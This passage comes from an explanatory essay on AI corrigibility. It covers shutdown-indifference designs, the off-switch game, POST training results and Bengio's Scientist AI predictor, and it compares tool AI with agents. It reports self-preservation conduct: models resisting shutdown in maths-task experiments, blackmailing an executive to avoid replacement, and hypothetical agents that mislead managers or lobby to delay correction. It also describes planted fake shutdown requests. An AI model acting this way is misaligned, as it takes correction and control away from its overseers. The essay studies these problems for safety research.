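| Obeys the button | 99.99 | 0 | 99.99 | 99.99 |
| Ignores the button | 100 | −1,000 | 1,100 | 100 |

The correction cancels the whole penalty for a helper that keeps running, so the agent builds the helper that ignores the button, and a larger penalty would make no difference. For the same reason, the agent would not use any resources to repair a broken button. Arbital's *Utility indifference* defines the goal as including an agent that wants to preserve the switch, but this formula does not achieve that.

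The formula can also reward an agent for shutting itself down when things go badly. Soares and colleagues give the example of a coin toss that is worth 10 for heads and nothing for tails. If the agent just watches, its expected score is 5. If it builds an arm that presses the shutdown button on tails, the button stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads, so the normal branch is worth 10. The correction makes the shutdown branch worth 10 too, so the agent builds the arm. A hospital agent might similarly arrange to be switched off whenever the waiting list grows.

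Soares and colleagues suggest that a different way of reasoning about hypothetical cases might fix the coin problem. They think it would be harder to give the agent a reason to maintain the shutdown button, because the refund that makes it indifferent to shutdown is central to the method. U_S, the utility function for shutting down, is also hard to write, since an agent running heavy machinery might endanger people nearby if it stopped at once.

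### An objective that people can replace

*AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (Holtman, 2020) applies the same kind of compensation to changes of objective. The agent has a fixed outer reward function that reads the current objective from an input terminal. People can upload a new objective, including one that makes the agent shut down. When they replace objective p with objective i, the agent receives a one-time balancing reward of V_p − V_i, where V_p and V_i are the most reward it could expect from then on under p and i.

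Holtman tests this on a simulated car factory that can build ten cars per step for 25 steps. A petrol car scores 2 and an electric car scores 1. After six steps, people decide they prefer electric cars and upload a new objective that scores petrol cars at −2. The agent can delay the change by building only nine petrol cars in a step and spending the rest of its resources on lobbying.

Without the balancing reward, the agent lobbies, because it earns up to 20 points per step before the upload and only 10 afterwards. With 19 steps left, and ignoring the discount on later rewards, the old objective is worth 380 points and the new one 190, so the balancing reward is the difference, 190. With this reward, the agent earns 500 points in total no matter when the upload happens, and each step of lobbying reduces that total by 2. In the simulation, it never lobbied, however effective lobbying was.

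Holtman proves two properties of the agent in a Markov decision process. The agent always takes the action that would be best if its present objective lasted forever, provided that the terminal correctly passes on the previous objective. It is also indifferent to who controls future uploads if the design suitably shields the terminal. But the agent might dismantle the terminal for spare parts or build helpers that lack one. Holtman says extra safety layers can reduce some of these risks, while others are much harder to address.

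These proofs use exact values of V. Holtman also describes a learning agent meant to have both properties from the moment people switch it on. But if a trained network only approximates V, the payment may not match what the agent expects to gain or lose, which would leave some incentive to delay or hasten an upload.

### An agent that is unsure what people want

Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues took a different approach in 2017 with the off-switch game, in which an attempt to switch the agent off gives it information about what people want.

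Suppose the hospital agent has a plan that is worth u to the hospital. It doesn't know u, which may be negative, but it has probabilities for the possible values. It has three options:

- carry out the plan, which is worth E[u];
- switch itself off, which is worth 0;
- propose the plan and wait for a manager to allow it or switch the agent off.

If the manager knows u and decides correctly, waiting is worth E[max(u, 0)]. Since max(u, 0) is never less than u or 0, waiting is at least as good as either alternative. Its advantage over acting is E[max(−u, 0)], the average harm the manager prevents.

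For example, suppose a plan is worth 10 with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2. Acting immediately is worth 4 on average, and waiting for managers who always decide correctly is worth 8, so the agent waits. If it later learns enough to put the probability of the good outcome at 0.99, acting is worth 9.7 and waiting 9.9, so it gains little by waiting. If the managers decide wrongly 5 per cent of the time, waiting is worth 7.4 in the earlier case, which is still better than acting. In the later case, waiting is worth only about 9.4, which is less than acting, so the agent goes ahead without asking.

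Deference therefore fades as the agent becomes more certain, which would be harmless if its certainty were justified. Soares and colleagues had already pointed out that an agent can be uncertain about the wrong things. They imagine one that maximises people's internal satisfaction but doesn't know whether opiates or stimulants work better. It would observe people to find out, but it would still resist being turned off, because the programmers' mistake is in the objective.

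Aran Nayebi's 2025 design for the off-switch game ranks the agent's objectives in this order: deferring to people, keeping the switch usable, telling the truth, having little impact and doing the task. The weights are far enough apart that no gain on a lower objective can make up for a loss on a higher one. If disobeying a shutdown command loses the agent 100 points and all the lower objectives together can add at most 10, disobeying always lowers its total score.

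Nayebi proves that this agent is corrigible in a single round of the game, even if it sees only part of the situation. For many rounds, he bounds the probability of a violation, including when the agent builds helpers. The learned objectives can be imperfect, but the proof assumes that their average errors are small and that the agent plans almost optimally. Errors that are small on average can still be large in unusual situations, which a strong optimiser may seek out. The design also doesn't help to check an agent that an attacker has rewritten at will, since the undecidability results for arbitrary programs apply to such an agent.

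### When an agent will interfere with the button

The philosopher Elliott Thornley asked in 2024 which agents would leave a shutdown button alone. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, sets out Thornley's theorem. An agent can leave the button alone, try to prevent a press, or try to cause one. The theorem assumes that:

- its preference between two options does not depend on what else is available;
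- if it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z;
- it prefers a higher chance of a better result;
- moving probability between results it is indifferent between makes no difference to it;
- it plans by predicting its own later choices;
- it does not care whether it has tried to manipulate the button, only about what follows.

Under these conditions, an agent will reliably try to prevent the shutdown button from being pressed if it prefers what it expects to happen without a press, and will reliably try to cause a press if it has the opposite preference. Interfering makes the result it prefers more likely, and the conditions give it no reason not to interfere.

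Thorstad objects that the theorem leaves out the effect of the request to shut down. His dog would rather eat something disgusting than not, but drops it when told to. Similarly, a shutdown request gives an agent evidence that carrying on is dangerous. An agent that cares about people's wishes would also not be indifferent between obeying a request and evading it, so it would violate the theorem's last condition. Thorstad concludes that the theorem does not show that an agent about to cause a catastrophe would be hard to shut down.

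That seems right about the theorem. But corrigibility is supposed to protect people when an agent's objective is wrong, and they need that protection least when the agent reliably cares about their wishes.

### Training an agent not to care how long it runs

Thornley proposes giving the agent no preference about when it shuts down. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) calls this condition Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST), where a trajectory is everything that happens until the agent shuts down. The agent has preferences between many trajectories of the same length, but none between trajectories of different lengths.

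An agent that follows Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST) lacks a preference between trajectories of different lengths, which is different from being indifferent between them. Suppose the agent can collect 2 coins on a short trajectory, or 3 or 4 on a long one. If it were indifferent between the short trajectory and each of the long ones, it would also have to be indifferent between 3 and 4 coins. POST avoids this by making the agent's preferences incomplete, so that it doesn't rank some pairs of options. In practice, the agent picks a length at random and then does as well as it can for that length.

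Together with other conditions, POST implies that the agent never sacrifices anything to change its chances of running for a short or a long time. Suppose the hospital agent can treat 60 patients by noon or 100 by evening, and each shutdown time is equally likely. By misleading its managers, it could raise the chance of running until evening to 90 per cent, but it would treat one fewer patient in either case. An ordinary agent would mislead them, because this raises the expected number of patients treated from 80 to 95. An agent that meets the conditions compares outcomes with the same shutdown time. It would not mislead the managers, because it would then treat 59 patients instead of 60 by noon, or 99 instead of 100 by evening.

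To train this behaviour, researchers put the agent through the same task many times and reduce its reward for repeating a trajectory length. The reward for a coin of value c in round i is

λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m,

where λ is between 0 and 1, a is how often the agent has already chosen this length, k is the number of available lengths, and m is the most it could collect at this length. With λ = 0.9 and two lengths, an agent that has chosen the long one in all four earlier rounds has its reward multiplied by 0.81 if it does so again and by about 1.23 if it switches. The agent can't remember its earlier choices, so its best policy is to choose each length half the time and collect all the coins it can.

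Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) first tried this with simple agents in a gridworld, in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*. The later version, *Towards shutdownable agents*, reports tests on larger neural networks in many gridworlds and on two language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The language models were trained on 2,048 written problems, each offering a good and a bad option for both a short and a long trajectory. On new problems, Qwen's probability of choosing a long trajectory fell from 99.5 per cent before training to 49 per cent afterwards, and the trained model almost never chose a bad option.

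A harder test used 500 problems of a kind the models had not seen in training. In each, the model could pay to make a later shutdown more likely. Training reduced the average probability of paying from 62 to 30 per cent for Qwen and from 42 to 23 per cent for Llama. Paying was the most likely answer on over half the problems before training and on fewer than 1 per cent afterwards. This is promising, but a model that samples its answers would still pay in roughly a quarter of cases. Llama also became reluctant to influence shutdown even when doing so improved its score at every length.

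An agent that is neutral about how long it runs can be less productive. In an example from Cullen and colleagues, an agent can collect 2 coins on a short trajectory, or press a button that delays shutdown and collect 4. An ordinary agent always presses the button, while a neutral one presses it half the time and averages 3 coins. The study's measure of usefulness leaves out this loss because it compares the agent only with the best result for the trajectory length it chose. Thorstad points out that the loss can be arbitrarily large if running longer brings in enough coins. The loss should be smaller where people alone decide how long an agent runs.

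POST also does not require an agent to make its helpers obey shutdown. A defender of the proposal accepts this in the discussion of the later version, but argues that exact copies of a neutral agent would also be neutral, and that a neutral agent would not sacrifice anything to hide its helpers from people.

None of the formal designs appears to have been trained at scale. Cullen and colleagues know of only three designs with any experimental support, including POST, and say that many of the others are hard to implement with machine learning or to test on today's agents. The POST experiments used models with 8 billion parameters that chose from a list of answers instead of carrying out long tasks.

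### How current models respond to shutdown

Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research asked thirteen models to solve a list of maths problems. Partway through, each model learned that requesting the next problem would run a script to shut it down. A model counted as resisting if it still answered later problems. According to Thorstad, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted between 88 and 95 per cent of the time. An instruction to allow shutdown reduced the rate to 2 per cent for o3 and 0 for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. When the instruction took priority over everything else, Grok 4 still resisted 2 per cent of the time.

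In *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity*, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025) ran a similar test at Google DeepMind with Gemini 2.5 Pro. They counted anything other than immediately requesting the next problem as non-compliance, a stricter definition than Palisade's.

| Instructions to Gemini 2.5 Pro | Immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| Complete the maths problems | 7% |
| Also, allow shutdown if a warning appears | 84% |
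| Allowing shutdown comes before everything else | 100% |
| The same, but a newer model will replace you | 100% |

Each result comes from about 1,000 runs. o3 and o4-mini also never tried to avoid shutdown with the last two sets of instructions, and all three models complied whenever shutdown came after they finished the task. Gemini's written reasoning often treated the warning as part of a puzzle. Rajamanoharan and Nanda conclude that conflicting instructions explain the resistance better than a drive to survive, although they don't rule out a weak one. Even zero failures in 1,000 runs is consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 0.3 per cent.

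A commenter replies that resisting shutdown to finish a task is what the theory predicts. On this view, a clear instruction outweighs the incentive to resist without removing it, and designers can't write an instruction for every harmful shortcut. The post's defenders answer that a goal people set in a prompt is much easier to control than one a model carries from task to task. Another commenter cites an Anthropic experiment in which most models blackmailed an executive to prevent their replacement, even without an explicit goal. Anthropic could not tell how much of this came from a desire for self-preservation and how much from poor reasoning or suspicion of the set-up.

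The maths experiments are good evidence that a task alone can make a model resist shutdown, but weak evidence that the model wishes to survive. Resistance caused by a task already matters for safety, because people will give capable agents long tasks and will not always foresee that finishing the task could conflict with being shut down.

More recent models mostly comply when they can confirm who is asking. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) inserted shutdown requests into records of coding agents at work and asked seven models to continue. The models could check whether each request carried the trusted operator's digital signature. Across 63,000 tests, non-compliance averaged 0.8 per cent on one set of programming tasks, 3.6 per cent on a set of command-line tasks and 1.4 per cent in real developers' sessions.

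The table gives results for the command-line tasks. The last column shows how often a model stopped because of a fake request that was planted in a file or query result and that the model had no way to check.

| Model | Ignored or refused, with signature check (%) | Ignored or refused, without it (%) | Stopped by a fake request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7 | 47.5 | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5 | 6.7 | 5 of 32 |
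| Kimi K3 | 3.9 | 29.1 | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1 | 4.0 | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4 | 7.3 | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3 | 3.7 | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0 | 23.0 | 1 of 32 |

Some apparent resistance is therefore reasonable caution. On these tasks, Fable 5 ignored many unsigned requests, but it complied with every signed one and almost never obeyed a fake. Doubt about who sent the request was also the most common reason models gave for continuing the command-line tasks.

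In the developers' sessions, 61 per cent of the non-compliant responses came after the model had checked the signature and found it genuine, so doubt about the request does not explain all of the non-compliance. Some of these models agreed to stop but chose the wrong command, while others put the task first. Kimi K3 once confirmed a request and then postponed shutdown because it had not submitted its finished work.

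Biyani and colleagues tested only how models respond after they receive a request, so an agent that persuaded its operators never to send one would get a perfect score.

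## Can a system that only predicts be kept free of goals?

Designers of a corrigible agent try to give it goals that don't conflict with correction. Another approach is to build a system with no goals to protect. It would only answer questions, and people or separate software would make the decisions. For example, a hospital could ask it how likely a patient is to have complications if an operation moves from Tuesday to Friday, and a manager would choose the day.

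Researchers call such a system an oracle. In 2012, Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote about how to control and use one. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes the early work on oracles as an attempt to contain a fully formed superintelligence. But a contained oracle with goals of its own could still pursue them through its answers. The paper instead proposes training the system so that it is unlikely to develop goals.

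The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed this design, called Scientist AI, in 2025. In June of that year he launched LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, to build it. According to Campus Technology's *New Nonprofit to Work Toward Safer, Truthful AI* (2025), LawZero started with nearly $30 million from donors. LawZero (2026) announced in September that Canada and Germany had committed up to 300 million Canadian dollars. In a non-technical overview, LawZero divides agency into means of acting, pursuit of goals, and intelligence. Scientist AI is meant to have as much intelligence as possible and little of the other two.

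The central component of Scientist AI is the Predictor, a neural network that takes a statement and returns the probability that it is true. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, the statement is "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030" and the Predictor returns 0.05.

### Recording who said what

A language model learns to continue human writing, so it may also learn to imitate human drives such as self-preservation. Developers then usually reward it for answers that people approve of, which favours answers that influence people. Bengio and colleagues think that both stages of training can produce implicit agency, meaning goal-directed behaviour that no designer specified.

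To prevent the imitation, they would convert all the training data into two kinds of record:

- A factual observation states a direct measurement, the output of a computation or a proven result.
- A communication act states that somebody said or wrote something, with the source and date. It is true even if what they said is false.

Suppose a referral letter says that a patient has stopped taking a blood thinner. The dataset would record that a named doctor wrote this on 3 March. "The patient has stopped" is a separate statement that nobody has observed, and the Predictor has to estimate its probability. During training, a component called the Explainer proposes statements that might explain each record. For every claim, these must include the statement that the claim is true.

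Suppose, for illustration, that 70 per cent of such patients have stopped the drug. Doctors write "has stopped" for 95 per cent of them, but also for 60 per cent of the others, because they copy old letters. A system that imitates doctors would write "has stopped" with probability 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.6, or about 0.85. If a user asks the Predictor whether a patient whose letter says "has stopped" has really stopped, the right answer is 0.665/0.845, or about 0.79. *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* (Bengio, 2025) explains that a user can ask either question by choosing between the two forms. Only the answer to the factual form gives the system's conclusion about the world.

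Bengio and colleagues specify what this conversion must achieve but give no algorithm for it. Mistakes in the conversion could be serious because the Predictor treats every factual observation as certain.

The unobserved statements might also acquire the wrong meaning. "The patient was harmed" could come to mean "the records show that the patient was harmed", an ambiguity that also affects the Bayesian harm bound. When asked which part of the programme might prove hardest, Bengio named this kind of drift. He and his colleagues expect the system to learn the intended meaning because that meaning has to agree with measurements, paraphrases, translations and contradictory claims from many sources. This is plausible for common words, but they list it as an assumption to test.

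### What the Predictor should converge to

The target of training is a Bayesian posterior, which is what remains of an initial set of beliefs after taking the evidence into account. The initial beliefs, P₀, cover a vast range of causal models of the world and give more weight to those with short descriptions. If D is the fixed dataset, the ideal answer to whether y is true in context x is

P(y | x) = P₀(y | x, D).

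Training minimises a loss that is zero only if the Predictor gives this answer to every question. Bengio and colleagues call such answers honest because they depend only on the initial beliefs and the data, not on the consequences of giving them. An honest answer can still be wrong if the data are poor.

Nobody can calculate this posterior exactly, so the network has to approximate it. It can answer directly, or it can use the Explainer to propose intermediate statements, then estimate the probability of each and average the results. The accuracy results hold in the limit of enough data and computation, and do not establish how large the errors are for a network of a given size.

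### What consequence invariance forbids

The second source of goals is feedback from the world. LawZero gives the example of a footballer on Brazil's team who wants to predict its World Cup results accurately. He can predict a defeat and then play badly. Similarly, if a hospital system forecasts a quiet Friday, managers may send staff home and cancel operations, which makes Friday quiet. Training that rewarded forecasts for coming true would favour a system that makes self-fulfilling forecasts.

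Consequence invariance rules out such rewards by requiring that the training objective, the updates to the network and the choice between saved versions not depend on the actual or predicted effects of the Predictor's answers. This excludes both reinforcement learning from users' approval and keeping whichever version made the most accurate forecasts in deployment. Consequence invariance is stricter than MONA, which trains an agent on an overseer's judgement of each step and so still rewards the agent for pleasing the overseer.

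The Predictor may still learn to forecast the effects of its own answers. Developers may also add observed effects as ordinary records to the dataset for a later training run. The rule could be hard to follow, since developers normally improve a product by looking at how well it works for customers.

Bengio and colleagues also define consequence invariance formally. A Predictor is consequence-invariant if it gives the same answer to a question before and after any relabelling of future events that changes neither the past nor any initial probability. A training process is consequence-invariant if it updates relabelled Predictors in exactly the same way as the originals. The exact posterior provably satisfies the condition for Predictors.

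In their example, a marker moves left or right along a number line, and published forecasts influence its direction. Swapping left and right is a permitted relabelling. If an invariant Predictor's forecasts push the marker right when it is at 3, they must push it left when it is at −3. The Predictor therefore cannot steer the marker to 5 from every starting point, but it could steer the marker to 0, because swapping left and right leaves 0 where it is.

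How much the formal condition protects against depends on how many such symmetries the world has and whether the Predictor's language can express them. Outcomes in a hospital seldom come in matching pairs, so the condition may rule out little there. Bengio and colleagues do not analyse this limit or specify exactly how the condition relates to the informal ban on feedback.

### Withholding dangerous answers

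An honest answer can be dangerous, so separate software, called the Scaffold, controls whether the user sees it. The Scaffold gets two probabilities of a specified harm from the Predictor, one if the answer is released and one if it is withheld, and compares their log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)). If releasing the answer raises the log-odds by a threshold α or more, the user receives the message "noprediction" instead.

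In LawZero's example, a user asks whether certain steps would produce a deadly toxin. The Predictor puts the chance at 55 per cent but estimates a 30 per cent chance that releasing this figure would lead to harm, so the Scaffold withholds it. If the chance of harm without an answer were 1 per cent, answering would raise the log-odds of harm by about 3.7. Doubling a risk of 1 in 1,000 raises the log-odds by about 0.7, so the test is also sensitive to rare harms.

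This guardrail averages over theories using the posterior, whereas the Bayesian harm bound uses the most pessimistic plausible theory. The guardrail also assumes that silence is the safe choice. That assumption can be wrong in a hospital, where a nurse may urgently need to know whether two drugs interact.

Small risks can accumulate too. With α = 0.1, the Scaffold could release 100 answers that each raise the log-odds of harm by 0.09. If these increases add up, the odds rise about 8,000-fold, from one in a million to almost 1 per cent. Bengio and colleagues therefore add the condition that the guardrail would keep the total increase below a limit, A, if the Predictor matched the posterior exactly. They say developers must check or assume this for each use.

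### The main bound

The theorem concerns Predictors that do not match the posterior. It calls a Predictor dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of the harm by more than A, compared with never answering. Bengio and colleagues group possible Predictors into bands with similar losses, so that those in the same band are about equally far from the posterior. Then

chance that training yields a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R.

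R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band before training, when the network's weights are random. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share within a band. If R is at most one in a billion and C is at most 1,000, the chance that the trained Predictor is dangerous is at most one in a million.

In the proof, the dangerous share of each band after training is at most C times its initial share, and so at most C × R. The overall chance is an average over the bands, so it is also at most C × R. The theorem holds throughout training, which matters because a network could pass through a dangerous stage on its way to the posterior.

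LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes the chance of a dangerous system as extremely small under clearly stated conditions. But the theorem gives only the product of two unknown numbers, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that neither can be calculated directly in practice.

The safety argument depends most on the assumption that C is small. Training finds networks that are extremely rare among random ones, so the rarity of dangerous networks alone offers little protection. The evidence for a small C is theoretical. Because consequence invariance removes any signal that rewards causing harm, training could favour dangerous Predictors only by accident, for example if the features that make a network good at prediction also tend to make it dangerous. This is a good reason to expect a smaller C than in reinforcement learning, but it doesn't show that C is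 small enough.

The case for a small R is that serious harm requires many coordinated errors. Bengio compares this to winning at Go by playing randomly. If only 1 move in 100 is good and a win takes 100 good moves, the chance of winning is 10^−200. Bengio and colleagues apply similar reasoning to a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. If harming 100 users takes 100 wrongly approved messages each, and 1 Predictor in 100 makes any given error, the chance of all 10,000 errors is 10^−20,000.

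They stress that this calculation, unlike the theorem, assumes independent errors. I think that assumption is badly wrong for neural networks, where one learned tendency affects many answers. If 1 Predictor in 1,000 generally underestimates psychological harm by enough to approve all those messages, R is at least 0.001, however many messages the harm requires. Bengio and colleagues recognise a version of this problem in an appendix, saying the sparsity can collapse if harmful errors lie in directions that the loss hardly penalises. Their argument also doesn't apply to harms that a single modest error could cause, such as one wrong answer about a drug dose.

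Researchers could partly test the numbers by training many Predictors, grouping them by loss and searching each group for dangerous ones. Finding many would show that R or C is too large, but finding none would not prove that both are small.

Bengio and colleagues offer a simpler result for readers who doubt the claim about C. With enough computation, the Predictor approaches the posterior, so the guarded system becomes as safe as the posterior would be. This result still depends on the accuracy assumptions and an adequate guardrail, and it does not establish when the system becomes safe.

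### Could a hidden optimiser arise anyway?

Training might produce a network that contains a goal-directed search process, even though nothing rewards the goal. Bengio and colleagues reply that the theorem applies regardless of what causes the errors. They argue that a hidden optimiser would have to underestimate harm across many questions, which would raise the loss, and that such patterns should be rare among Predictors with the same loss. If the optimiser reasoned in words, it should also be detectable from the Explainer's statements.

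They accept that a network could hold beliefs that never appear in words. This is part of the problem of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), or getting a system to report what it has learned. Bengio argues that safety needs only a partial solution. The Predictor may fail to report something it has learned, but with enough data and computation its confident answers will be right. Harm is usually uncertain, so he would ask whether the posterior probability of harm lies in a given range, which is either true or false. An operator can then block any action unless the Predictor confidently reports a low risk. The weak point is again the assumption of enough data and computation, because a hidden optimiser is a worry about networks that have not reached that limit.

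### Predictions that change what they predict

Suppose a hospital publishes an oracle's forecast of the chance of a staff shortage on Friday. If it publishes 10 per cent, people come to work as usual and the chance is 10 per cent. If it publishes 80 per cent, many stay at home to avoid a bad shift and the chance is 80 per cent. Either forecast would be accurate, so an oracle that prefers one outcome could choose the forecast that makes it more likely.

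Bengio and colleagues keep this choice out of the Predictor by treating publication as an outside action. The Predictor answers separate questions, such as how likely a shortage is if the hospital publishes 10 per cent, and each has a single answer. The Scaffold then looks for a figure that remains correct after publication. If there are several, it chooses by explicit criteria that people can audit, such as the lowest risk of harm. If there are none, it can pick the figure that comes closest to remaining correct. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026), which studies questions with several self-consistent answers, also locates the problem in the Scaffold. Choosing between the two forecasts still means choosing what happens on Friday, but people can see and change the rule the Scaffold uses.

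### Does the Scaffold bring agency back?

A system that predicts what a skilled manager would do can become an agent if a few lines of code carry out its predictions. When a questioner raised this, Bengio agreed, but replied that people would then control when the system acts as an agent, and that anyone who asks what an agent would do again faces problems such as instrumental goals. Bengio and colleagues likewise say that the whole system may be agentic even if the Predictor is not.

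A goal written in readable code is better than one hidden in a network's weights, but it can still be incomplete. The code may contain only the instruction "find the plan that most shortens the waiting list", while the Predictor supplies the plan, so the search could again find the plan that moves injured patients to an outside clinic. The guardrail might catch that plan if the designers specified the harm well, but Bengio notes that designers must also stop agents from exploiting the guardrail's errors. *AI Safety* (2026) treats Scientist AI as one layer of protection and recommends adding partly independent controls.

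### Can it compete with reinforcement learning?

Useful systems often have to search databases, run code and plan experiments, and developers commonly train these skills by rewarding success. Bengio and colleagues would have the Scaffold handle these steps and give the results to the Predictor as context. If a learned component chooses which tool to use, they would reward it only for improving the Predictor's accuracy. They also argue that the converted data contain everything needed to predict the next word, so the Predictor should keep all of a language model's expressive power.

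The Predictor could therefore in principle represent what a language model represents, but training might not find equally good solutions with similar resources. Bengio and colleagues provide no evidence that it would perform as well as systems trained by reinforcement learning. Letting the Predictor itself learn from the results of its actions might close a performance gap, but it would violate the conditions of the safety argument.

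### What the argument leaves out

Bengio and colleagues list several risks that their guarantee doesn't cover:

- people who deliberately use an honest Predictor to do harm, even though the guardrail may stop some of them;
- honest, uncoordinated mistakes caused by too little data or computation;
- agents built on top of the Predictor;
- hazards that the posterior misses because the data say too little about them;
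- data or initial beliefs that somebody has rigged to produce harmful answers;
- hostile inputs designed to mislead the system;
- several Predictors that interact.

The theorem also uses the posterior itself to measure danger, so the posterior serves as the world model M. If the data contain nothing about a new drug interaction, a Predictor can count as safe while its answers harm patients.

### Experiments so far

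No experiment on a trained Scientist AI Predictor appears to have been published by December 2026. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* is purely theoretical. LawZero's researchers have published an experiment in which they disturbed a sentence by altering the internal activity of existing language models, and the models could often identify which sentence it was. The result is relevant to whether models might notice that they are being trained, but the experiment didn't test the Predictor.

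LawZero's immediate aim is to build a guardrail that companies could attach to existing models, according to The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, an enthusiastic article from November 2026, reports that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. The full design requires training a Predictor from scratch, because an ordinary language model may already have learned to imitate people. Bengio and colleagues suggest first fine-tuning an existing model on converted data to test whether the method improves safety and accuracy. Researchers could also check whether the model answers a factual question consistently when they paraphrase or translate it, and whether it distinguishes "x is true" from "someone claimed x" in subjects where its training data contains almost only claims.

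## Which socially important tasks can be done without autonomous agents?

A system that only predicts, such as Scientist AI, can replace an agent only where people can finish the job using its predictions. Storm forecasting is clearly such a task. Stopping an intruder in a computer network is a less clear case, because a prediction may come too late for a person to act on it.

### Tools that stop before acting

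In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell, made an early case for doing without agents. His *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* reviewed the institute, which later became MIRI and hoped to develop a theory for giving a very powerful AI harmless goals. Karnofsky imagined that the institute had a formal argument that its AI was safe, and that 100 highly qualified people had checked it. He still put the chance of catastrophe above 90 per cent, because the definition of safety or the AI's model of the world could be wrong, and nobody would have tested the theory before relying on it.

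His alternative was tool AI. A tool and an agent both first calculate which action would score best on some measure, given a fixed set of data. The agent then carries out that action, while the tool only displays it, along with its likely effects and the alternatives. Google Maps, for example, scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic and shows the best one, which the driver is free to ignore.

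A hospital could use its booking system in the same way. The system would rank plan C first, and a manager could reject it after seeing that it sends patients to an outside clinic within hours of surgery. This works only if the display includes that detail. Stuart Armstrong has pointed out that a tool's summary may leave out the drawback that matters most to people.

Karnofsky also answered some objections. If a tool needs more data, it can report which data would help, and people can collect them. If developers want it to improve itself, they can run it for a set number of rounds to produce a new tool. He thought every intelligent system can probably separate scoring an action from carrying it out, but he was less sure of this. Programmers can see that separation in a route planner but may not be able to see it in a neural network.

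### Services instead of one agent

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) extended the idea from single programs to all of AI. In its model, comprehensive AI services, many systems each perform a bounded task with bounded resources. One service develops new services, so the collection can eventually do everything a general agent could. Rohin Shah's summary, also called *Reframing Superintelligence*, describes the core idea as looking at how people will develop general intelligence, instead of assuming that it will arrive as a single agent.

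Drexler separates the process that improves a system from the system in use. With self-driving cars, for example, a central team gathers the experience of the whole fleet, trains a better version, tests it and sends it out, instead of having each car learn from its own trips. Developers can also limit what information a component receives and what it remembers between tasks, and they can have independent systems criticise its work.

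Drexler responds to an example from MIRI in which a superintelligent system told to cure cancer steals resources and kidnaps people for experiments. He argues that nobody would develop cancer research as one task for one system. The research consists of modelling cells, designing experiments, choosing which projects to fund, running trials and much else, and different systems could help with each. The law already requires people to oversee experiments on patients, so human oversight is part of the work.

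Drexler also argues that strong optimisation makes a component safer, because a system optimised for a bounded task spends no effort on anything else. This is a reasonable response to the fear that a translation program will try to take over the world, but not to the problem of Goodhart's law, which applies to bounded tasks too.

### Why people may prefer agents

Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* argues that agents will outcompete tools for two reasons, one of them economic. By Amdahl's law, speeding up one step of a process helps less as the other steps come to dominate the total time, and when a person uses a tool AI, the person is the slow step.

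The faster an AI works, the greater the speedup from removing human checks. Suppose a job takes ten minutes, nine for the AI's work and one for a person's check. Removing the check saves a tenth of the time. If the AI becomes a hundred times faster, the job takes 1.09 minutes with the check and 0.09 minutes without it, so removing the check makes the job about twelve times faster.

The human check may also lose its value. In "advanced chess", where people play with the help of programs, the human partners at first chose most of the moves. By about 2007, according to Gwern, games were increasingly decided by human mistakes, some as trivial as a misclick. Today the human partners mostly prepare openings.

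Gwern also argues that acting makes a system more intelligent, because a system that chooses its own experiments can learn as much from a fraction of the data. Gwern adds a short proof that agents are never worse than tools. An agent can always decline to act and work as a tool, so it performs as well as a tool where acting is useless and better elsewhere. The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when not to act.

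A more serious limitation of the proof is that "better" means a higher score, and a wider search also finds more plans like C. Many of the actions on Gwern's list are also harmless because they happen inside the computer, such as deciding which part of an input to concentrate on, how fast to learn and which examples to study next. A tool can do all of these. Only the last group, actions that change the environment, needs an agent, though a tool can still recommend an experiment for a person to approve.

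The economic argument is stronger. It implies steady pressure to remove people, although Gwern accepts that regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow this.

### When services add up to an agent

Ngo (2019), in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, describes a dilemma for Drexler. More powerful services are harder to make safe individually, but weaker ones are harder to combine into something that can compete with a single agent.

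Ngo doubts that many tasks can be divided cleanly among separate services. To write his essay, he had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and revise it as he went, and he can't see how separate services would share that impression. He also argues that many tasks require the same abilities, so building one system with all of them would be more efficient. Language models support this second point, since a single model now translates, summarises and writes code.

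The services also need an overseer to combine them. For arbitrary tasks, it would need broad knowledge of the world and the ability to make and monitor long plans, and if it had goals, it could use the other services to pursue them. A few lines of code could turn Scientist AI's Predictor into an agent. Similarly, a short program that linked the hospital's forecasting, booking and letter-writing services could recreate the hospital agent, even though each service would still pass its own tests.

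Drexler accepts much of this. He sees no sharp line between safe services and unsafe agents, and he calls for research into how combined services might begin to behave like an unsafe agent. But he disagrees about how strongly competition will push people out of decision-making. Missile defence and rapid trading have to be automatic because they leave no time for a person to decide, but strategy usually leaves time, and a system that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options for people to choose from. A strategy that people have approved in advance can still include very fast responses.

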